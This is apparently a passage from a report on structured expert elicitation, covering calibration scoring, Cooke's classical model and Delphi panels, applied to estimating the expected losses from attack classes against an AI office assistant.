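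For dramatic cyber events, that base rate may be very low. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) reports on a public forecasting contest that ended in June 2023. Of its 31 yes/no questions with a clear result, 30 resolved to "no". The crowd's forecast was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31, but someone who always answered "no" would have been right on 30. Someone who answered 5% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.03. A forecaster can therefore look very accurate just by knowing that headline events are rare. The organizers chose many of the questions because the events would be striking, so the results don't show how often routine attacks happen.

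### Signs of a good estimator

A company that can't test its experts will probably choose them by seniority or reputation. In *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014) checked whether such signs correlate with good calibration. They ran four surveys on different areas of cyber security, with 271 participants in all. Calibration had no significant correlation with experience or self-declared expertise, but it did correlate significantly with consensus, meaning how closely a person agreed with the others. That correlation averaged 0.407.

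A correlation of that size accounts for only about 17% of the variation in calibration. Agreement among experts is also a poor guide to accuracy when they share a source of error. The five members of Panel X gave similar estimates that were all far too high, which could happen if they had all read the same report of a successful attack. Together with de Wit's survey, the result suggests that experience makes security professionals more confident but not better calibrated. Seed questions, whose answers the organizers know or will soon know, are a more direct way to find out whose estimates deserve weight.

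Security experience may not even lead to different forecasts. In his master's thesis, *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, Chenette compared security professionals with other IT professionals in 20 surveys about security events. He found no support for the claim that the security professionals' judgments were distinct. This doesn't prove that the groups are the same, and similar forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. But the result suggests that an experienced systems administrator could be useful on a panel.

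In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) for a forecasting tournament. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

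### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number or ranking the estimator saw earlier. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) describes an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and its median answer was 512. The other group saw the same numbers in descending order, and its median answer was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little, so those who started with the small numbers gave lower estimates.

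An anchor can shift estimates even when it is irrelevant to the question. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Experienced people are also susceptible to anchoring, according to *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022).

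Someone ranking AI attacks may have seen last year's severity score, a published top-ten list or a baseline figure from the organizers. Few studies have directly tested whether this shifts security experts' estimates, an effect called anchoring. *Fooling with facts* (2019) cites anchoring experiments on criminal sentences, property prices and the likelihood of nuclear war. *Mental Firewall Breached* describes anchors in a cyber task, but the task measured which attacks people chose, not how likely they thought an attack was. De Wit and colleagues suspected anchoring between their first two cases but could not confirm it.

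The closest evidence on how seeing a previous score affects estimates comes from software engineering. Wyrich and colleagues showed people different values of a made-up measure of how comprehensible some code was, then asked them to rate the code themselves. Ratings shifted towards the value shown, with a large difference between the groups of about 1.3 standard deviations. But people may have trusted the measure because they thought it was real, and relying on a number that seems informative is not necessarily a mistake.

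*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) reports a randomized trial with a different result. Some reviewers scored a flawed paper and then a corrected version, while others saw only the corrected version. Anchoring on the low initial scores would have made the first group's final scores lower than the second group's, but the trial found no significant sign of that. Anchoring may therefore be weaker when experts have a clear reason to revise and time to think about it.

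An outdated baseline can also mislead forecasters who don't anchor on it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people about 2025. The survey gave the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies as $4.7 billion, based partly on figures from August 2024. By the end of 2024, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline explains at most a small part of the error. Anyone who gives a baseline to an expert panel, such as the Delphi panel behind the risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), should state the baseline's date and source.

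A team could test for anchoring by showing last year's ranking to only half its experts, but it would learn little from a small panel. With ten people in each half and as much scatter as in de Wit's survey, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more between the halves about four times in ten. Collecting everyone's estimates before showing any earlier score is easier, but it doesn't help with well-known public lists. The people who vote on a new edition of OWASP's top ten, for example, already know the previous one.

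### Estimates that depend on AI progress

Some estimates about AI attacks depend on an unstated forecast of when AI will gain certain capabilities, and experts have often predicted those capabilities too late. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

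The error mattered because the experts' risk estimates depended on how well AI did on the test. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher figure applied soon after they answered.

Forecasters made the same kind of error in cyber security. The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis expected the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks, to rise from 35% to 62% during 2025, but it reached 82%. Epoch AI thinks some respondents ignored the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. However, their median forecasts were nearly exact for two other benchmarks and too high for one on software engineering.

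Experts can also overestimate how much a capability will help people in practice. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which novices tried laboratory tasks with or without language models from the summer of 2025. The median forecast was that 27% of those with the models would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without them. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with models, although there were only 17 of them. The trial is weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026. Still, experts can underestimate gains in test scores and overestimate their practical effect, so adding a fixed correction for AI progress would not work.

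Asking for conditional estimates reveals the unstated forecast behind an expert's figure. Suppose an expert on the office assistant expects 50 class A attempts a year because attackers still write each hidden instruction by hand. The team can also ask how many to expect once attackers have a tool that writes the instructions automatically. If the answer is 100, class A moves ahead of class B as soon as such a tool appears. The team then knows to watch for the tool and doesn't have to guess when it will arrive.

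## Eliciting probabilities and weighting experts

The office assistant's security team needs nine figures: the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss for each of the three attack classes. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get such figures, and their uncertainty, from people who know the field. Some steps prevent known kinds of error, and others measure the error that remains.

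### Choosing and briefing the experts

The three factors require different kinds of knowledge. People who attack systems for a living know which methods are worth the effort. Defenders know what arrives in the company's mail and what the filters catch. Model builders know why a model follows some planted text and ignores the rest. The assistant's operators know which files it can reach and how much harm a leak would do. A panel from only one of these groups may share a source of error, as Panel X did. In *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, Hanea and Nane (2019) use gender, age, experience, affiliation and world view as rough signs of how diverse a panel's opinions will be.

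They also want experts, stakeholders and decision-makers to have separate roles. A manager whose budget would grow if class A were ranked first should not be estimating class A.

Before the session, the organizers send out a briefing document. According to *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), it should explain how to answer the questions, why they are in that format and how the organizers will evaluate the answers. It must not give away the answers to any seed questions. One or two specialists should try out the questions to find ambiguous wording. Anyone who helps write the seed questions can't serve on the panel.

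### Writing a question

A good question is about a quantity that someone could in principle observe. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) recommend describing a thought experiment, meaning a measurement possible in principle but not in practice.

A bad question for class A would be "How likely are hidden instructions to become a serious problem for the assistant?" It gives no time period, leaves "serious" undefined, and mixes how often attackers try with how often they succeed. Two experts could answer 10% and 90% while expecting the same events, and no later event would show who was right.

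A better question would be: "In the first twelve months after launch, how many of the emails and web pages that our assistant opens will contain text planted to make it act against its user's wishes in the same session? Count each email or page once, whether or not the assistant obeys." Someone could find the answer by reading everything the assistant opened, though no company would pay for that. The question also uses the same definition of an attempt as the expected-loss formula.

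When experts estimate a very small percentage for a rare event, they often give 0% as their low value, which leaves no room for the truth to be lower. Hanea and Nane suggest asking for frequencies instead, such as how many of 10,000 planted messages would succeed. Small whole numbers cause a similar problem. If an expert's best guess is that one of ten coral reefs will become diseased, the only lower answer is zero, so the expert can't name a value with a 5% chance of the truth falling below it. Class B has this problem because the most likely number of attempts in a year is zero. The team can instead ask how many of 1,000 similar packages attackers will compromise in a year. An answer of 20 would match the earlier guess of one in 50.

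### The four-step question

The experts then answer in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest number you consider plausible?
2. What is the highest number you consider plausible?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true number lies between your low and high values?

The best guess comes third because, if given first, it could act as an anchor and make the range too narrow. Asking for the two ends separately makes people search their knowledge twice. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite an experiment in which this slightly reduced overconfidence compared with asking for a single range. In the fourth step, experts say how much they trust their range, so they don't have to construct one for a confidence level someone else chose.

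Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared this four-step format with a three-step version in which the organizers set the confidence level. In three studies, 79 specialists in public health and ecology gave ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 68.1% of the time, which the researchers describe as much less overconfidence than in earlier studies. Two of the studies favoured the four-step format, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.18 standard deviations.

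Because experts state different levels of confidence, the team has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 50 attempts, and she is 70% confident that the true number is between 20 and 150. A simple way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives about 11 to 179. This is an approximation, and it can produce impossible values such as a negative number of attempts.

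Each expert should also write down the reasons for their estimate before hearing anyone else's view. If a senior person speaks first, the others may move towards that person's estimate, and the panel then provides less independent information than its size suggests. Written reasons also reveal misunderstandings, such as when an expert who was asked to count messages writes "about five campaigns a year".

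Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts give private estimates before feedback and discussion. The experts don't have to meet in person. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a remote exercise in which 76 participants answered four-step questions about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

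### Calibration training

Practice can make experts' ranges more realistic. Goldenson and Stoddard (2013), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, tested this at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their 36 participants were mostly graduate students with industrial experience. In sessions of about three hours, participants answered questions with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. After each set of questions, they saw the correct answers and discussed how to do better.

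Fourteen people gave ranges for the answers to four sets of general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Hoover Dam. The median participant's ranges contained 40% of the answers in the first set and 80% in the last. Twenty-nine people did the same for three sets of questions about software projects, such as how many lines of code a program had, and the median rose from 10% in the first set to 70% in the last.

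The software result is weaker evidence for training, although it looks more impressive. The second and third sets gave more background on each project and added data on similar ones, so participants had more information as well as more practice. The general-knowledge questions came with no added information, and participants seem to have improved on them mainly by widening their ranges, from a median width of 50% of the correct answer to 83%. Neither experiment had an untrained comparison group, and both groups were still overconfident at the end.

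The training may not carry over fully between subjects. Seven people took the general-knowledge training the day before the software questions, and one of them wrote, "Went back to my bad habits for the first test". The team should therefore include practice questions about security and give experts relevant background data.

### Cooke's classical model

Training doesn't show whose estimates deserve the most weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, weights experts by their answers to seed questions. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, the values they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

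The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. Let N be the number of seed questions, p_k the expected share in bin k and s_k the actual share. Then

D = Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

T = 2 × N × D

calibration score = the chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least T

An empty bin adds nothing to D. A perfect fit gives T = 0 and a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the fit gets worse. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

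Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bins. The shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so

D = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044

T is then 2 × 10 × 0.044, or about 0.89, and the score is 0.83. That is the highest possible score with ten questions, because 5% of ten is half a question. A score of 1 takes at least 20 questions.

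| True values in each bin | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

The last expert is badly overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside the expert's ranges when only about one should have. Hanea and Nane report this expert's score as about 10⁻², but their formula gives 0.0018.

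Small differences between good calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers, except that four of the second expert's medians were exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts in the bin below it, so the second expert's four bins held 1, 6, 2 and 1 true values, and the score was only 0.39. They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good. With ten questions, the chi-square distribution used to calculate the score is also a poor approximation.

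The expert with 0, 5, 5, 0 scores 0.55, although the ranges may have been uselessly wide. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If r_k is the share of that range taken up by an expert's bin k, then

information on one question = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

and the expert's information score is the average over all seed questions. For percentages, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100 as the overall range. An expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 then scores 0, because those answers spread the probability evenly over the whole range. Answers of 5, 25 and 45 score 0.61, and answers of 5, 15 and 25 score 1.22. Halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles doubles the score in this case.

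An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst usually tries various cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the seed questions. Here is an invented panel for class A, with a cutoff of 0.05:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Mean estimate of attempts |
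|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 52% | 40 |
| Q | 0.39 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 48% | 60 |
| R | 0.0018 | 2.40 | 0.004 | 0 | 400 |

Equal weights give an average of 167 attempts and an expected loss of about $133,000, which puts class A first. Performance weights give about 50 attempts and $40,000, which puts class A behind class B. Expert R gave the narrowest ranges but did not benefit from them, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less.

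The combined forecast should average the experts' probabilities, not their percentiles. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely, whereas averaging the probabilities keeps most of the probability in the two ranges the experts gave.

The choice also affects the central estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from an equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times the error from a performance-weighted one. Equal weighting requires no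 seed questions, so a team can benefit from asking experts for ranges even if it doesn't measure their performance.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Most of the evidence comes from a database at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), where Cooke worked. Cooke and Goossens, in *Experience with Expert Judgment*, report that it contains more than 67,000 probability distributions from experts, in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, rescored 45 of the studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If the experts were perfectly calibrated, about 5% should score that low.

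Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies in the database. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers judged the weights by the method's own score and on the same seed questions used to set them. Reusing those questions gives performance weights an unfair advantage in the comparison.

A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and checks them on the rest. In a first attempt, the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40.

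Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. The tester then checks this forecast against the missing tail, which it gave only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction, so the weighted forecast always looks worse than it is.

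Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues later extended the test. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 of 49 studies would be about one in five million.

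Performance weights give narrower ranges than equal weights, but not better calibration. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights, both close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the information score was about twice as high with performance weights. A team that uses equal weights can therefore expect a well-calibrated range, but it may be too wide to rank classes A and B.

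One remaining objection is that a study with ten seed questions has only two left for testing in each split. Another is that the main comparison still uses the method's own score. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100% across splits. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

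Calleo simulated panels of eight experts and judged the forecasts with a standard penalty for inaccurate percentiles instead of the method's own score. With the usual search for the best cutoff, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the forecasts were little or no better than with equal weights. Without a cutoff, the penalty was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. Real experts may behave differently, but these results are a reason for a small team to be wary of giving one person most of the weight.

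*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites another objection, from Bolger and Rowe, that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids. If experts differed only by luck, any weights would be noise. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel, which created artificial experts with no lasting skill. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts therefore do differ in skill, though the researchers estimate that luck could fully explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

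### Seed questions for new AI attacks

The shuffling test shows only that skill persists from one seed question to another. The classical model's main assumption is that skill on seed questions also carries over to the questions the team cares about. This assumption is safer when the seed questions closely resemble those questions.

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by whether the answer exists yet. They prefer questions on the same subject whose answers will arrive soon after the session, and they treat existing answers from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. For class A, the options might look like this:

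| | Answer arrives after the session | Answer exists, but the experts don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Share of planted messages that the assistant obeys in next month's red-team test | Results of an unpublished test of the company's previous assistant |
| Neighbouring subject | Number of phishing emails that staff report next month | Number of phishing emails in last year's mail log |

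Biologists have faced the same shortage of data. For a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, researchers had no past cases to ask about, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the first species. A security team could similarly ask about the same attack on an older assistant and a different attack on the new one.

Hanea and Nane recommend seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, and they advise against questions that only test memory. They cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving percentiles tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Yes/no questions are a poor choice for the classical model because it needs so many of them. Hanea and Nane's 2019 paper gives a rule of thumb of at least 288 questions if experts sort events into ten probability bands. For quantities such as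 counts and percentages, Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a typical workshop.

Fifteen questions may provide less evidence than they seem to. If they all concern phishing in the same month, one large campaign could push every answer above the experts' medians, and experts who misjudged only that campaign would appear to be wrong on all fifteen questions. In Calleo's simulations of seed questions with a shared cause, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05. In three real studies with such questions, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The team should therefore draw its questions from different months, systems and kinds of attack.

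Skill at estimating one factor may not carry over to another, so seed questions about phishing volumes can set weights for attempts but not for success rates. Separate weights for attempts, success and loss would take about 45 seed questions, which is too many for most companies. A company with only a few loosely related seed questions should probably use equal weights and treat a very low calibration score as a reason to question that expert's ranges. With 15 or more good questions, it can calculate the ranking with equal weights and again with calibration-based weights to see whether the order changes.

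In 2020, a team in Graz, Austria, used the method to estimate the risk of a multi-step cyber attack. Experts gave minimum, most likely and maximum values for frequency, vulnerability and impact (roughly, attempts, chance of success and loss). The team weighted the experts by their calibration and information scores, then combined the estimates along the attack path, keeping the uncertainty at each step. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the weights made the estimates more accurate.

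### Judging attacks by the attacker's capability

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND described 38 ways of stealing a model's weights and judged how feasible each would be for five categories of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. It also proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable category of attacker than the last.

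This approach avoids the hardest estimate, how often attackers will try. It suits an AI developer that has decided to keep out criminal groups and wants to know what that requires. But feasibility alone can't produce an expected loss, and ranking risks by feasibility can give a different order than ranking them by expected loss. Almost anyone can send the office assistant an email with hidden instructions (class A), whereas compromising a software package (class B) takes more skill. Ranking by ease of attack would put A ahead of B, although B has the higher expected loss.

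Later work has tried to estimate the missing factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success. Experts estimate these with the IDEA protocol, and a computer simulation combines their ranges. The method covers people who use AI to cause harm, but the same factors apply to attacks on AI systems. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on actual harm are too scarce to test such models properly.

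The two approaches work well together. Suppose amateurs make 45 of the 50 class A attempts and succeed 1% of the time, while professionals make the other five and succeed 11% of the time. The total is still one success a year, but professionals account for 0.55 of that. A filter that stopped every amateur and no professional would block 90% of the attempts but only reduce the expected loss from $40,000 to $22,000.

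## Running a Delphi panel

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. They can learn from each other and notice when they understood a question differently. Weighting allows neither, because it combines estimates that experts made on their own.

### The rounds, step by step

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the classic procedure. Experts read a briefing and independently send a facilitator their estimates with written reasons. The facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of where the experts agree and the reasoning behind unusually high or low answers. The experts then revise or keep their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers converge.

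Anonymity makes it easier for panelists to disagree and to change their minds. If nobody knows which answer came from the head of security, a junior engineer can contradict it, and the head of security can drop it without embarrassment.

Suppose five experts estimate how many times a year attackers will compromise a software package that the office assistant uses (class B). Their first answers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 4, which average 1.18. At a 30% chance of success and $400,000 per success, class B's expected loss would be about $142,000. The written reasons show that the expert who answered 4 counted every package with a published security flaw, but the question was about packages to which attackers had added malicious code. In the second round, this expert answers 0.6 and the others keep their estimates. The average falls to 0.5 and the expected loss to $60,000.

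The feedback cleared up a misunderstanding, but the experts still disagree. The lowest estimate gives an expected loss of $12,000 and the highest gives $120,000, so class B could still rank last or first. If their reasons show that they disagree about how quickly package registries remove malicious releases, the team should look for records of past removals. A third round without new evidence would probably just wear down the experts with the highest and lowest estimates.

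Classic Delphi is slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Assessing the office assistant requires only nine figures, but with the four-step question each expert must give 36 numbers per round, plus reasons.

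### How the IDEA protocol differs

The IDEA protocol, a shorter variant, usually has two rounds with a discussion in between. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. It does not aim for consensus. The organizers combine the final estimates mathematically, so the panelists don't have to agree.

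Live discussion makes a panel less anonymous, because participants hear who makes each argument. A facilitator can limit this effect by showing the estimates without names and asking the group to make the best case for the highest and lowest answers before anyone defends their own.

Murray and colleagues tested a very quick version in a two-hour online workshop. For each question, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five to compare and discuss answers, and two and a half to revise them. The organizers split the experts into two groups because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

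This pace was probably too fast. Two experts misinterpreted the question. The organizers confirmed this only in conversations after the workshop and had to exclude those experts' answers. A facilitator could catch such mistakes earlier by asking each expert to restate the question in their own words before the first estimate.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Estimates can converge without the panel learning anything. Suppose each expert moves a fraction w of the way from their own estimate x towards the panel's average m:

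new estimate = x + w × (m − x)

If w is one half, the spread of the estimates halves, but their average is still m. The panel agrees more, but its combined estimate is only as accurate as before.

Moving towards the median can make the combined estimate worse. Panel Y's five estimates of class A's success rate (0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 5.3%) had the right average, 2%, but a median of 1%. If all five experts moved halfway towards the median, their new estimates would be 0.6%, 0.75%, 1%, 2% and 3.15%. The range would halve, so someone who saw only the second round would have more confidence in the estimate. But the average would fall to 1.5%, and class A's expected loss would drop from $40,000 to $30,000.

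Feedback makes a panel more accurate when it includes good reasons. The expert who answered 5.3% may have noticed that the mail filter doesn't scan attachments. The others can check this and raise their estimates if the summary mentions it. But this expert looks like an outlier when the summary gives only the median, and may then abandon the most useful information on the panel.

The team should ask for a reason with every revision and keep the first-round estimates. A revision explained by a new fact or a corrected misunderstanding is better evidence than one explained by "moved closer to the group". When comparing rounds, the team should include only experts who answered both, because losing those with unusual views can by itself shrink the spread of estimates.

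### Delphi compared with averaging and open discussion

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They did better than groups that discussed the questions freely in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two.

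If Delphi and simple averaging were equally good, Delphi would win 12 or more of 14 studies by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats open discussion is weaker, since five or more wins out of six would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods. Many of the experiments used students and simple factual questions, so they have little in common with a panel of specialists estimating how often attackers will try something new.

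Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues as evidence that the discussion in the IDEA protocol makes answers more accurate. A company can check this itself by including seed questions in both rounds. If the second-round average is no closer to the true answers than the first-round average, the discussion may have produced only agreement, although a handful of questions is too few to be sure.

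### A panel of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

The largest recent Delphi study of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ranked much broader categories than attack classes. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

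For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who gave 15% to minor harm, 40% to substantial, 25% to severe and 20% to catastrophic would have a mean severity of

0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

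Five risks had the highest mean severities if organizations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
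| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The ratings only weakly determine the order of the top five risks. Their mean severities differ by just 0.05 points, and all five intervals for the chance of catastrophic harm include 17% to 18%. Competitive dynamics ties for first by mean severity but ranks fourth of the five by chance of catastrophic harm. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two risks are equal, though. The 8.7-percentage-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is larger than chance would usually produce between two independent groups of raters.

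The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for errors that most of the experts share. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panelists were risk specialists without a forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

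Mean severity is also a poor substitute for expected loss, because each step up the scale adds one to the score but multiplies the financial loss by about a hundred. If a typical substantial loss is $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion, the expert in the calculation above would expect a loss of about $20 billion. Another expert who divided the points equally between substantial and severe harm would also have a mean severity of 3.5 but expect a loss of only about $0.5 billion.

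Different people rated different risks, which makes the ranking harder to interpret. Experts rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. A risk can rank high because its specialists are more pessimistic than the experts who rated the other risks.

Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field especially striking, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture. A security team that asks "What worries you most?" may also get a different ranking than one that asks for estimates of attempts, chance of success and loss.

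### What the panel concluded about attacks on AI

One of the 24 categories, AI security vulnerabilities, covers weaknesses in AI systems, development tools and hardware that attackers can exploit. Of the 272 experts, 103 claimed expertise in it. It ranked outside the five most severe risks, so its mean severity was at most 3.44. It also ranked outside the five most common concerns, so at most 21.6% of the experts chose it. Assuming that governments and organizations took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at between 5% and 10% on average. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart, shows the full distribution for each risk.

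These results can't rank the office assistant's attack classes because hidden instructions, compromised packages and poisoned memory all fall into this one category. The study's scale also counts losses from $10,000 to $1 million as minor harm, so a $40,000 loss and a $400,000 loss get the same rating.

The written comments are more useful to a security team than the score. One expert expected attackers' opportunities to grow faster than defences as companies add agents, plugins and outside components. They thought signed software, strong isolation and practised incident response would make the worst outcomes less likely, but substantial incidents would stay common because more organizations would be using AI. Another pointed out that a model processes an administrator's instructions and a user's text in the same way, so the defence has to come from outside the model, and external filters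 make mistakes.

The comments also show that feedback did not resolve a disagreement over definitions. One expert objected to the panel's median rating of AI users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that users suffer the harm but developers and deployers are the ones exposed to the attack. Saeri and colleagues had defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity to harm, so a single rating can't show how an expert weighed the two.

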